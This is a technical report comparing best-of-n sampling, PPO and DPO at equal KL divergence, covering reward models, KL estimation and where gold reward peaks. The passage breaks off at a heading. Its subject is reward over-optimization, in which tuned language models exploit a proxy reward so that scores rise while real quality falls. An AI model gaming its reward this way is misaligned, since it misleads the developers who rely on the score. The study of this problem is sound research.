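# When over-optimization sets in at equal KL divergence: best-of-n sampling, PPO and direct preference optimization compared

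## What are the three methods, and why compare them by KL divergence?

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. A developer starts from a model that already answers prompts, collects judgments about which of two answers is better, and adjusts the model so that it produces more answers of the better kind. The starting model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. It serves as the reference policy, the fixed point from which one measures how far the tuning has moved. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs.)

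Tuning of this kind tends to help at first, but further tuning often makes the answers worse even as the number it maximizes keeps rising. This is over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This report compares three common ways of tuning, which are best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO, and direct methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model.

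### From preference pairs to a proxy reward

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. For a prompt x, the reference policy or a similar model generates two answers, and a labeler picks one; write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. To get from picks to a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that a labeler prefers the first answer with probability

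p(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A lead of 1 in reward means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. Only the difference counts, so one can add the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt without changing any prediction. That looks like bookkeeping, but DPO depends on it.

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), as the score for answer y to prompt x. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes the score of the preferred answer y_w above that of the rejected answer y_l. The learned score, called the proxy reward, is an estimate from limited data, so a strong enough search for high scores will find answers whose scores are too high.

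To see that happen, an experimenter needs a second measure to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judgment. They judged human labels too expensive because the effects are small, a curve needs many points, and every point needs many labels. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and held back the rest for validation. After that, getting the gold score of any answer took one run of the gold model.

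*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For direct methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used a win rate as the gold measure, counting how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's summary of a forum post to the summary in the dataset.

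Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, because a gold reward model stands in for people, their set-up captures the gap between proxy and gold but misses the gap between gold and what people actually want. They also suspect that reward models resemble one another. If proxy and gold share some mistakes, the measured damage is presumably smaller than the real damage.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n changes no weights. For each prompt, it draws n answers independently from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy, and returns the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, this is the reference policy.

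The procedure still defines a policy with its own probabilities. Let F(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers to the prompt that score no higher than y. Ignoring ties, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n probability as

π_n(y) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y).

Best-of-n returns y when any one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. With n = 16, an answer of median score becomes about 0.0005 times as likely as before, while an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely. No answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of n. The method has to draw n samples for every prompt, for as long as the system is in use.

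### PPO and the KL-penalized objective

Reinforcement learning moves that extra computation into training. PPO (proximal policy optimization) runs in a loop. The current model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update to the weights makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. The loop then repeats with fresh samples from the updated model, which makes the method online. It is called "proximal" because it keeps each updated policy close to the previous one.

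A second restraint keeps the model near the reference policy. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over answers from the model π, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart (defined exactly below). In practice the penalty goes into the reward: each sampled answer earns r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). So an answer that the tuned model produces ten times as readily as the reference policy pays 2.3β in reward.

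Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out (β = 0) in all but one group of their PPO experiments, and KL in those runs grew with the length of training.

### The tilted policy and DPO

That 2023 paper introduced DPO, direct preference optimization, which begins with the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

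E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and define

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π_tilt) − log Z. Since log Z does not depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, the objective has exactly one optimum. This is the tilted policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

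For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1. The exponential multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and dividing by Z gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. Halving β would raise the third answer's probability to 0.80.

For a real model nobody can compute Z, since the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

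r(y) = β log(π_tilt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Read this way, any policy is the tilted policy of some reward, and the first term on the right is its implicit reward. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same in both. It cancels, leaving

p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

Every term here is a probability that the two language models can compute. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this expression over the preference pairs. This is the reward-model loss with the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. The method needs no separate reward model or new samples, so it can run offline on a fixed dataset. Each step makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues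 found that the model degenerated without this weighting.

DPO has relatives. The 2024 paper on over-optimization groups them as direct alignment algorithms, or DAAs, and writes one loss for all of them: the average over the dataset of g(z), where

z = β · [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))].

| Method | g(z) | Slope of the loss once z is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | −log σ(z) | Still downward, ever more gently |
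| IPO (squared) | (z − 1)² | Upward: a wider gap costs more |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | Flat |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss to avoid a problem that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one answer in a pair always wins, Bradley-Terry can fit that only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability however large β is. The squared loss instead targets a finite gap, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes as a log-ratio difference of 1/(2τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. This agrees with the table if β = 2τ. IPO also has a slightly different goal from DPO, since it maximizes the probability that an answer beats a rival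 rather than a Bradley-Terry reward.

Doing without a reward model does not remove the problem, for Rafailov and colleagues found that DAAs over-optimize too.

### KL as the common scale

The three methods have different dials. Best-of-n has n, PPO has β and the number of training steps, and a DAA has β and the number of passes over its data. None of these converts directly into another, but every setting yields a policy, and every policy lies at some KL from the reference:

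KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], averaged over answers y from the tuned model π.

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The tilted policy in the toy case lies 0.32 nats from its reference. That figure is the reverse KL, which averages over the tuned policy's answers. The forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers, and the two can differ greatly. If tuning removes answers that held half of the reference policy's probability and scales up the rest evenly, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the forward KL is infinite. For best-of-n, the reverse KL is roughly log n − (n − 1)/n and depends almost entirely on n.

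One argument for this scale is that KL divergence limits how much a policy can improve. Aouad and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They show that for any positive number t, a policy within K nats of the reference gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 in average gold reward. Choosing the best t gives an upper limit of σ√(2K), so a gain of two standard deviations requires at least 2 nats, and a gain of four requires at least 8. The limit applies to any way of choosing answers in this model, but real rewards may not be normally distributed.

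Gao and colleagues use d = √KL as the horizontal axis in their plots, on the grounds that KL behaves like a squared distance. If gold reward at first grows like the square root of KL, its early rise is a straight line on this axis.

Running a method at many settings, and saving the model along the way, gives a set of points, each with a KL and a gold reward. The frontier is the best gold reward the method reaches at each KL. The DPO paper drew frontiers for a task of writing positive film reviews, using 22 training runs measured every 100 steps. It considers reward and KL together because slightly more reward at a much higher KL is not obviously better. The peak KL is the KL at which gold reward is highest, and over-optimization sets in beyond it.

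According to Aouad and colleagues, the consensus remedy for over-optimization is to cap KL at a budget fixed in advance. A sensible cap is near the peak, so if the peak is at a different KL for each method, a budget that suits PPO could be useless for DPO.

### Why one might expect the three curves to coincide

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that PPO's KL-penalized objective and the DPO loss have identical optima if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. With the same reward and β, PPO and DPO should therefore both end at the tilted policy.

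Best-of-n has a different formula, but it also reweights the reference policy by an increasing function of the reward. In the toy case, best-of-3 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488. This distribution has a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from the reference and an average reward of 1.36. The tilted policy at the same KL has an average reward of 1.39, which is only slightly higher.

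*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a method's KL is no greater than the tilted policy's and its average reward is within ε of the tilted policy's, then its policy must lie within ε/β nats of the tilted policy. Two methods that both come close to the optimal proxy reward at equal KL must therefore give nearly the same answers, faults included. In the toy case, best-of-3 is about 0.025 nats from the tilted policy.

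Yang and colleagues also show that best-of-n, with n equal to the exponential of the KL budget, approaches the tilted policy as answers grow longer. The proof assumes that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens, but neither assumption holds for a real language model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) summarizes the known results as requiring bounded rewards and some regularity conditions.

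If we measure policies by win rate against the reference policy, much weaker assumptions are enough. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, and that no policy at the same KL can do much better. Their formulas give 80.0 percent for best-of-4 and about 80.4 percent for the best possible policy. The best policy is a tilt that uses the percentile F(y) in place of the reward. It is also IPO's target, provided that the rival answers come from the reference policy and labelers always choose the answer with the higher reward.

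Best-of-n is not always close to the tilted frontier. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) works through another three-answer case, in which the best answer has a probability of only 0.05 but most of the reward, and best-of-n stays well below the frontier until n reaches about 50. Equating the two densities in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that they match exactly only if the logarithm of the percentile happens to be a straight-line function of the reward.

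An experiment by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the difference in formula matters little in practice. They sampled 8,192 reference answers for each of 128 prompts, then applied best-of-n and the exponential tilt to the same pool, without training the policy further. As they added preference data, the highest achievable gold reward grew by the same law under both methods. For the smallest proxy, the law fit both almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.991). This result describes how the peak grows with data and doesn't show that the two reward curves agree at every KL.

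If PPO and DPO both reached the exact optimum for the same proxy reward, they would give the same answers at equal KL, and best-of-n using that reward would give nearly the same ones. We would then expect quality to peak at about the same KL for all three, and the bad outputs past the peak to look alike. But an actual PPO run stops before it reaches its optimum, or has no KL penalty and so no tilted policy to reach. DPO fits its implicit reward to a fixed set of preference pairs, and its training doesn't test that reward on the answers the tuned model later produces.

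## How is KL measured for each method, and are the numbers comparable?

KL values for best-of-n usually come from a formula, while those for PPO and DAAs are estimated from samples. For long, open-ended answers, plotting them all on one axis causes little distortion, provided that they are all reverse KLs for whole answers. The comparison is less reliable when answers are short, or when KL values are per-token or come from the training data.

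### Best-of-n: a formula in n

If the proxy reward varies continuously, so that no two answers to a prompt tie, the percentile F(y) of an answer y from the reference policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n draws n such answers and keeps the one with the highest percentile, U.

By the formula given earlier, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). The reference density is 1 everywhere, so this factor is also the density of U. KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

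KL = E[log(n · U^(n−1))] = log n + (n − 1) · E[log U].

The integral of log u · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1 is −1/n, so E[log U] = −1/n and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The prompt, the reference policy and the reward model have all dropped out.

| n | KL (nats) | log n | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 2.43 |
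| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues calculated all their best-of-n KL distances with this formula. Their largest n was 60,000, which gives a distance of 10 nats. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

The log n column is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, because KL is an average of log-ratios and none of them exceeds log n. This holds even when answers tie, since best-of-n can return an answer y only if at least one of the n draws is y, which has probability at most n · π_ref(y). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) derive the same bound differently in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* and note that it is looser than the formula. The difference is (n − 1)/n, which is always less than one nat.

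Best-of-n at 6.7 nats (n of about 2,200) can make an answer at most about 2,200 times as likely as it was under the original model. A trained model at the same KL can exceed that limit on some answers, as long as the log of the probability ratio, averaged over the trained model's answers, is still 6.7 nats.

### The formula is only an upper bound

Many papers treat log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL for best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound and that the true KL can be far lower.

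Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws are worse, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 4 the true KL is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the true KL is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.84. The true KL can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the KL of a policy that always returns the better answer, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

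The continuous derivation still explains why the formula can overstate the KL but never understate it. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, in order of reward, with each segment as long as the answer's probability, then best-of-n amounts to drawing n random points and returning the answer whose segment contains the highest one. The highest point has exactly the KL in the formula. Reporting only its segment discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence.

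How much the formula overstates KL for a language model depends on how probable the model's individual answers are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For δ = 10⁻⁹ and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.002 nats. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. For essays, summaries and chat replies, the formula should therefore be close to exact even at n = 60,000.

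The formula can overstate KL for short factual answers. If the best answer has probability ε under the reference policy, the true KL levels off at log(1/ε), but the formula keeps rising once n is well above 1/ε. Beirami and colleagues tested a few hand-picked instructions on Gemma 9B IT, a Google chat model. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. KL also levels off, for answers of any length, when the reward only marks them right or wrong. If a fraction p of the reference policy's answers is right and ties break at random, KL cannot exceed log(1/p).

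They also propose an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the answer that best-of-n actually returned. Write q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that none of n draws is that answer. The estimate is

q · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/ε).

For tiny ε this reduces to the old formula, and for large nε it approaches log(1/ε). In the two-answer example at n = 4 it gives 0.50. The new formula never exceeds the old one. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the new formula's average is never below the true KL. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical cases.

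So when a published best-of-n curve relies on the formula, the true KL at every point, including the peak, is at or below the plotted value.

Soft best-of-n picks among the n draws at random with weights proportional to exp(r/β), so its KL needs a different calculation. As n grows, the policy converges to the tilted policy and its KL stops growing, which makes log n a poor estimate. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that this KL never exceeds the tilted policy's. They also give an easily computed upper bound, which is log n minus the entropy of the normalized weights, averaged over many sets of draws. This bound exceeds the tilted policy's KL by less than log 2 for any rewards.

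### PPO and DAAs: an average over sampled answers

Training has no counterpart to n, so there is no formula to apply, and summing over every possible text is out of the question. But both the tuned model and the reference policy can compute the probability of any given text. The standard method, a Monte Carlo estimate, samples answers from the tuned model, computes log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for each, and takes the average. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

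log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y_<t)/π_ref(yₜ | x, y_<t)),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t.

KL is summed over tokens, so it depends on answer length. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) writes the KL of whole answers as the mean answer length times the mean KL per token. A model that shifts by 0.05 nats per token is 5 nats from its reference over 100 tokens and 20 nats over 400. If tuning makes answers longer, the total KL rises even when the per-token shift stays the same. An evaluation that cuts answers off at a fixed length lowers the measured KL.

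The log-ratio of a single answer is a noisy estimate of KL. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used DPO to tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 answers for each of 512 prompts and estimated a KL of 6.76 nats. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, repeated the experiment with their own tuned model and got 6.69. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 3.32 nats when based on one answer and 1.05 when averaged over ten. Some log-ratios are negative, so an average of only a few can also be negative, although the true KL never is.

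The noise also grows with the distance between the policies. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that for two nearby policies, KL is about half the variance of the log-ratio, so the standard deviation should be roughly √(2·KL). At 6.69 nats, this is about 3.7, not far from the measured 3.32, although the approximation is for nearby policies and these two are far apart.

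A typical experiment uses far fewer samples. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, estimated each KL from one answer to each of 256 training prompts. Their printed formula inverts the ratio, presumably by mistake, since this would make every KL negative. If their log-ratios varied as much as those of the tuned GPT-2, the standard error was about 3.32/√256, or 0.2 nats, plus a contribution from differences between prompts. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish 5 nats from 10, but too large to locate a peak to within a tenth of a nat.

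Averaging KL over prompts also hides how much it varies between them. With long answers, best-of-n has almost the same KL on every prompt, but a trained model's KL can vary widely. An average of 6 nats could mean 6 on every prompt, or 60 on a tenth of them and zero on the rest. Over-optimization might look quite different in these two cases, even though both would be plotted at the same KL.

### Newer estimators

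In 2020, John Schulman proposed a popular alternative to the plain log-ratio (often called K1). His estimator, now known as K3, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio. The extra term averages zero over the tuned model's samples, and the total can never be negative. But the extra term is enormous when the sample includes an answer that the reference policy produces often and the tuned model almost never produces. Re and colleagues applied K3 to whole answers and measured a single-answer standard deviation of 35.67 nats, about eleven times that of K1. In the experiment by Amini and colleagues, K3 also gave an average of 6.28 instead of 6.76, which they attributed to numerical instability.

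Amini and colleagues' own method keeps the sampled answers but replaces each token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. This adds little computation because sampling already produces the tuned model's distribution. The resulting estimate is never negative, and they claimed to have proved that its variance never exceeds that of the plain estimate.

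Re and colleagues found a counterexample in which the token-by-token estimate varies more than the plain one. Suppose the tuned model writes "ax" or "bx" with equal probability, and the reference policy writes "ax" a quarter of the time, "bx" a quarter and "bz" half. Both of the tuned model's answers have log-ratio log 2, so the plain estimate is exactly right for each. The token-by-token estimate is 0.14 for "ax" and 1.24 for "bx". In practice, the token-by-token estimate usually does better. It cut the variance by 14 percent for a tuned GPT-2, 23 percent for Tülu-3 (an open 8-billion-parameter chat model) and 68 percent for a version of Gemma-2, but did worse than the plain estimate on 12 percent of the Tülu-3 prompts.

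The choice of KL estimator matters more during training than when plotting the results. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator, using KL penalty coefficients β between 0.01 and 0.1, and 76 percent of the points on the combined reward–KL frontier came from models trained with their estimator. Estimating the penalty's gradient better can apparently shift a method's frontier.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that an estimator can measure KL correctly and still give the wrong gradient when used as a penalty. Putting K1 in the reward, as PPO implementations commonly do, gives the correct gradient on average. Putting K1 directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so on average it does not restrain the model, however large β is. K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, a relative of PPO, gives a biased gradient. Two implementations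 with the same β may therefore penalize different things, and either way one has to measure the KL of the finished model.

### Why β is not a KL value

In the penalized objective, β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL that a given β produces depends on the rewards. In the earlier example with three answers and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the tilted policy is 0.32 nats from the reference at β = 1 and 0.92 nats at β = 0.5. Doubling all the rewards at β = 1 also gives 0.92 nats. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy's KL is σ²/(2β²), so β = 0.1 gives 50 nats when σ is 1 and 200 nats when σ is 2.

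All of that assumes that training reaches the optimum, but it can fall well short. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at a fixed learning rate and several values of β. In theory a smaller β permits a larger KL, but β also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so a very small β means very small steps. At the smallest value, 0.0005, the model hardly moved. KL peaked at 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. Runs with nearly identical loss curves differed several-fold in KL. Plain gradient descent shows the effect clearly. The adaptive optimizers that most developers use partly mask it, though training with one of them also stalled at very small β.

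The meaning of β also varies between papers. In the IPO loss, Kruzhilov uses β for the parameter earlier called τ, so his β = 0.1 sets a target gap of 5 nats, while β = 0.1 in the earlier table sets a gap of 10 nats. Neither gap is the KL of the resulting policy.

This is why experimenters plot measured KL instead of β. The final models from a sweep of β and the checkpoints of a single run can all be plotted this way, but only experiments can show whether they fall on the same curve. They did in the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, where gold reward depended only on the KL a policy had reached, and a KL penalty acted like stopping early. Gao and colleagues add that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

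Tang and colleagues pooled checkpoints from offline runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, while their online results come from one fixed setting. Because a frontier consists of the best points, this favors the offline side, which has more chances of a lucky result.

### Log-ratios on the training data

DPO training software often logs the average of log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) over the preferred answers in the dataset. This has the same form as a reverse KL estimate and takes no extra computation, but reverse KL must be averaged over answers sampled from the tuned model. The dataset's answers usually resemble the reference policy's, so the average with its sign flipped is closer to the forward KL. It would be an unbiased estimate of the forward KL if the preferred answers were random samples from the reference policy, but labelers selected them, and other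 models may have written them.

Tang and colleagues plot this average over training. It falls below zero, most clearly in the offline runs, so the tuned models give the preferred answers less probability than the reference policy did. This is evidence about forward KL, but it can't be used to place a model on the horizontal axis of an over-optimization plot.

Confusing forward and reverse KL can cause large errors. For best-of-n with a continuous reward, the same percentile argument gives a forward KL of n − 1 − log n. At n = 16 that is 12.2 nats, against a reverse KL of 1.84. The two agree only when the policies are very close. Using K3 does not solve the problem, because it estimates neither KL on tokens from any source other than the tuned model, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

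### A checklist for "equal KL" plots

- Is the axis in nats per answer? Multiply per-token figures by the mean answer length before setting them beside best-of-n, and square the values if the axis shows √KL.
- Did the samples come from the tuned model? If they came from a dataset, the plot does not show reverse KL.
- For best-of-n, did the experimenters use log n − (n − 1)/n, and could the answers be short or the reward take only a few values? Then the curve belongs further left.
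- How many prompts and answers stand behind each KL estimate? With a few hundred single samples, ignore horizontal gaps of a few tenths of a nat.
- Did the experimenters sample in the same way for the KL and for the gold reward? Re and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, the model's unmodified probabilities, and stopped at 50 or 256 tokens. A lower temperature or a longer limit defines a different policy with a different KL.
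- How many runs and checkpoints went into each frontier?
- Does the argument need equal KL to mean equal optimization? Gao and colleagues warn against that reading, and a perfectly measured KL would not settle it.

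## Where does quality peak under best-of-n and under PPO?

Quality usually peaks at a much lower KL under best-of-n than under PPO. With a weak reward model, best-of-n answers can start to get worse before 10 nats, whereas some PPO runs have kept improving up to about 50. PPO also often reaches a higher quality at its peak. A better reward model moves both peaks to a higher KL.

### Early curves judged by people

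The earliest of these curves is based on human judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, and ran PPO with a range of KL penalties to test how far its reward model could be optimized. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters wrote. Summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. One policy in this test had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference policy.

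The same paper has human-judged quality curves for best-of-n, using different scores to select the best summary. With ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the learned reward models. So even for a single method, the peak depends on which score is optimized.

### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to such curves, using the gold reward model described earlier in place of people. Their policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The main experiment used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. After the runs, they shifted the gold scores to give the reference policy an average of zero and scaled them to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

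The best-of-n curve up to n = 60,000 could be estimated from one pool of answers per prompt, without a fresh batch for each smaller n. One can draw N answers per prompt, sort them from lowest to highest proxy reward, and calculate how often each would have the highest reward among n answers picked at random. The answer in position i does so in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups. Weighting the gold scores by these shares gives the expected gold score at each n. Neighboring points on the curve share most of their samples, so its smoothness is weaker evidence than it looks.

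With d = √KL, the gold reward R followed two different formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when their data stopped at n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the new results well when they later extended the experiment to 10 nats. They tested the PPO formula less strictly, fitting its coefficients to the low-KL part of curves they had already seen and checking it against the rest. The PPO formula also cannot be right near the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix that, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method.

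### Where the formulas put the peaks

Gold reward is highest where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β) and R* = α²/(4β).

Gold reward is back at zero at twice this distance, or four times the peak KL. (One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but under the formula that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For PPO the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

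d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*.

Under PPO, gold reward returns to zero at e times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the peak KL. It therefore declines more gently than under best-of-n, even relative to each method's own peak.

Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in charts, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for PPO. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which requires n to be about 1,400. PPO peaks at d = e², a KL divergence of about 55 nats.

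| KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 0.00 (n of about 200 billion) | 1.39 |
| 55 | out of reach | **1.48** |
| 100 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.02 |

Best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward here at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where PPO is at only 70 percent of its own peak. PPO's gold reward has still not declined at 25 nats. Best-of-n would lose its entire gain at that divergence, but reaching it would take an impractical number of samples.

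The PPO peak is also much harder to estimate. If β falls by 10 percent, to 0.18, the best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, but the PPO peak moves from 55 to 106. The PPO curve is also almost flat around its peak, staying within 6 percent of the maximum between 25 and 100 nats. A small error in the gold reward could therefore shift the apparent peak by tens of nats, so a published peak KL for PPO is better read as a rough range.

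### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave later and higher peaks. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. By the formulas above, a smaller β makes any peak beyond 1 nat both later and higher. For best-of-n, both coefficients varied roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimization, though the coefficients varied less regularly with data size than with model size. With fewer comparisons, reward models of every size were only slightly better than chance on held-out pairs, and optimizing against them achieved little. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655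 and a substantially better gold reward.

Policy size hardly affected where quality peaked. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the proxy overestimated their quality by almost the same amount. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that larger policies don't exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

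The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at any given KL without measurably improving the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two.

The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. At first, PPO needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later reaches a higher peak. PPO's higher peak therefore doesn't depend on using KL as the scale.

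Ordinary noise in the proxy would not produce any peak. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy reward, with slope

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward however far optimization goes, so it never falls. They therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and gold reward weakens.

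All these curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", answers were selected using a 12-million-parameter proxy. Best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both gave a remark about tornadoes, at −0.34, and best-of-30,000 gave a description of a pothole, at 0.55. The gold model thus scored a wrong answer above the right one, so a rise in a gold curve may not mean that quality has recovered.

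### Inconsistent labels bring the peak closer

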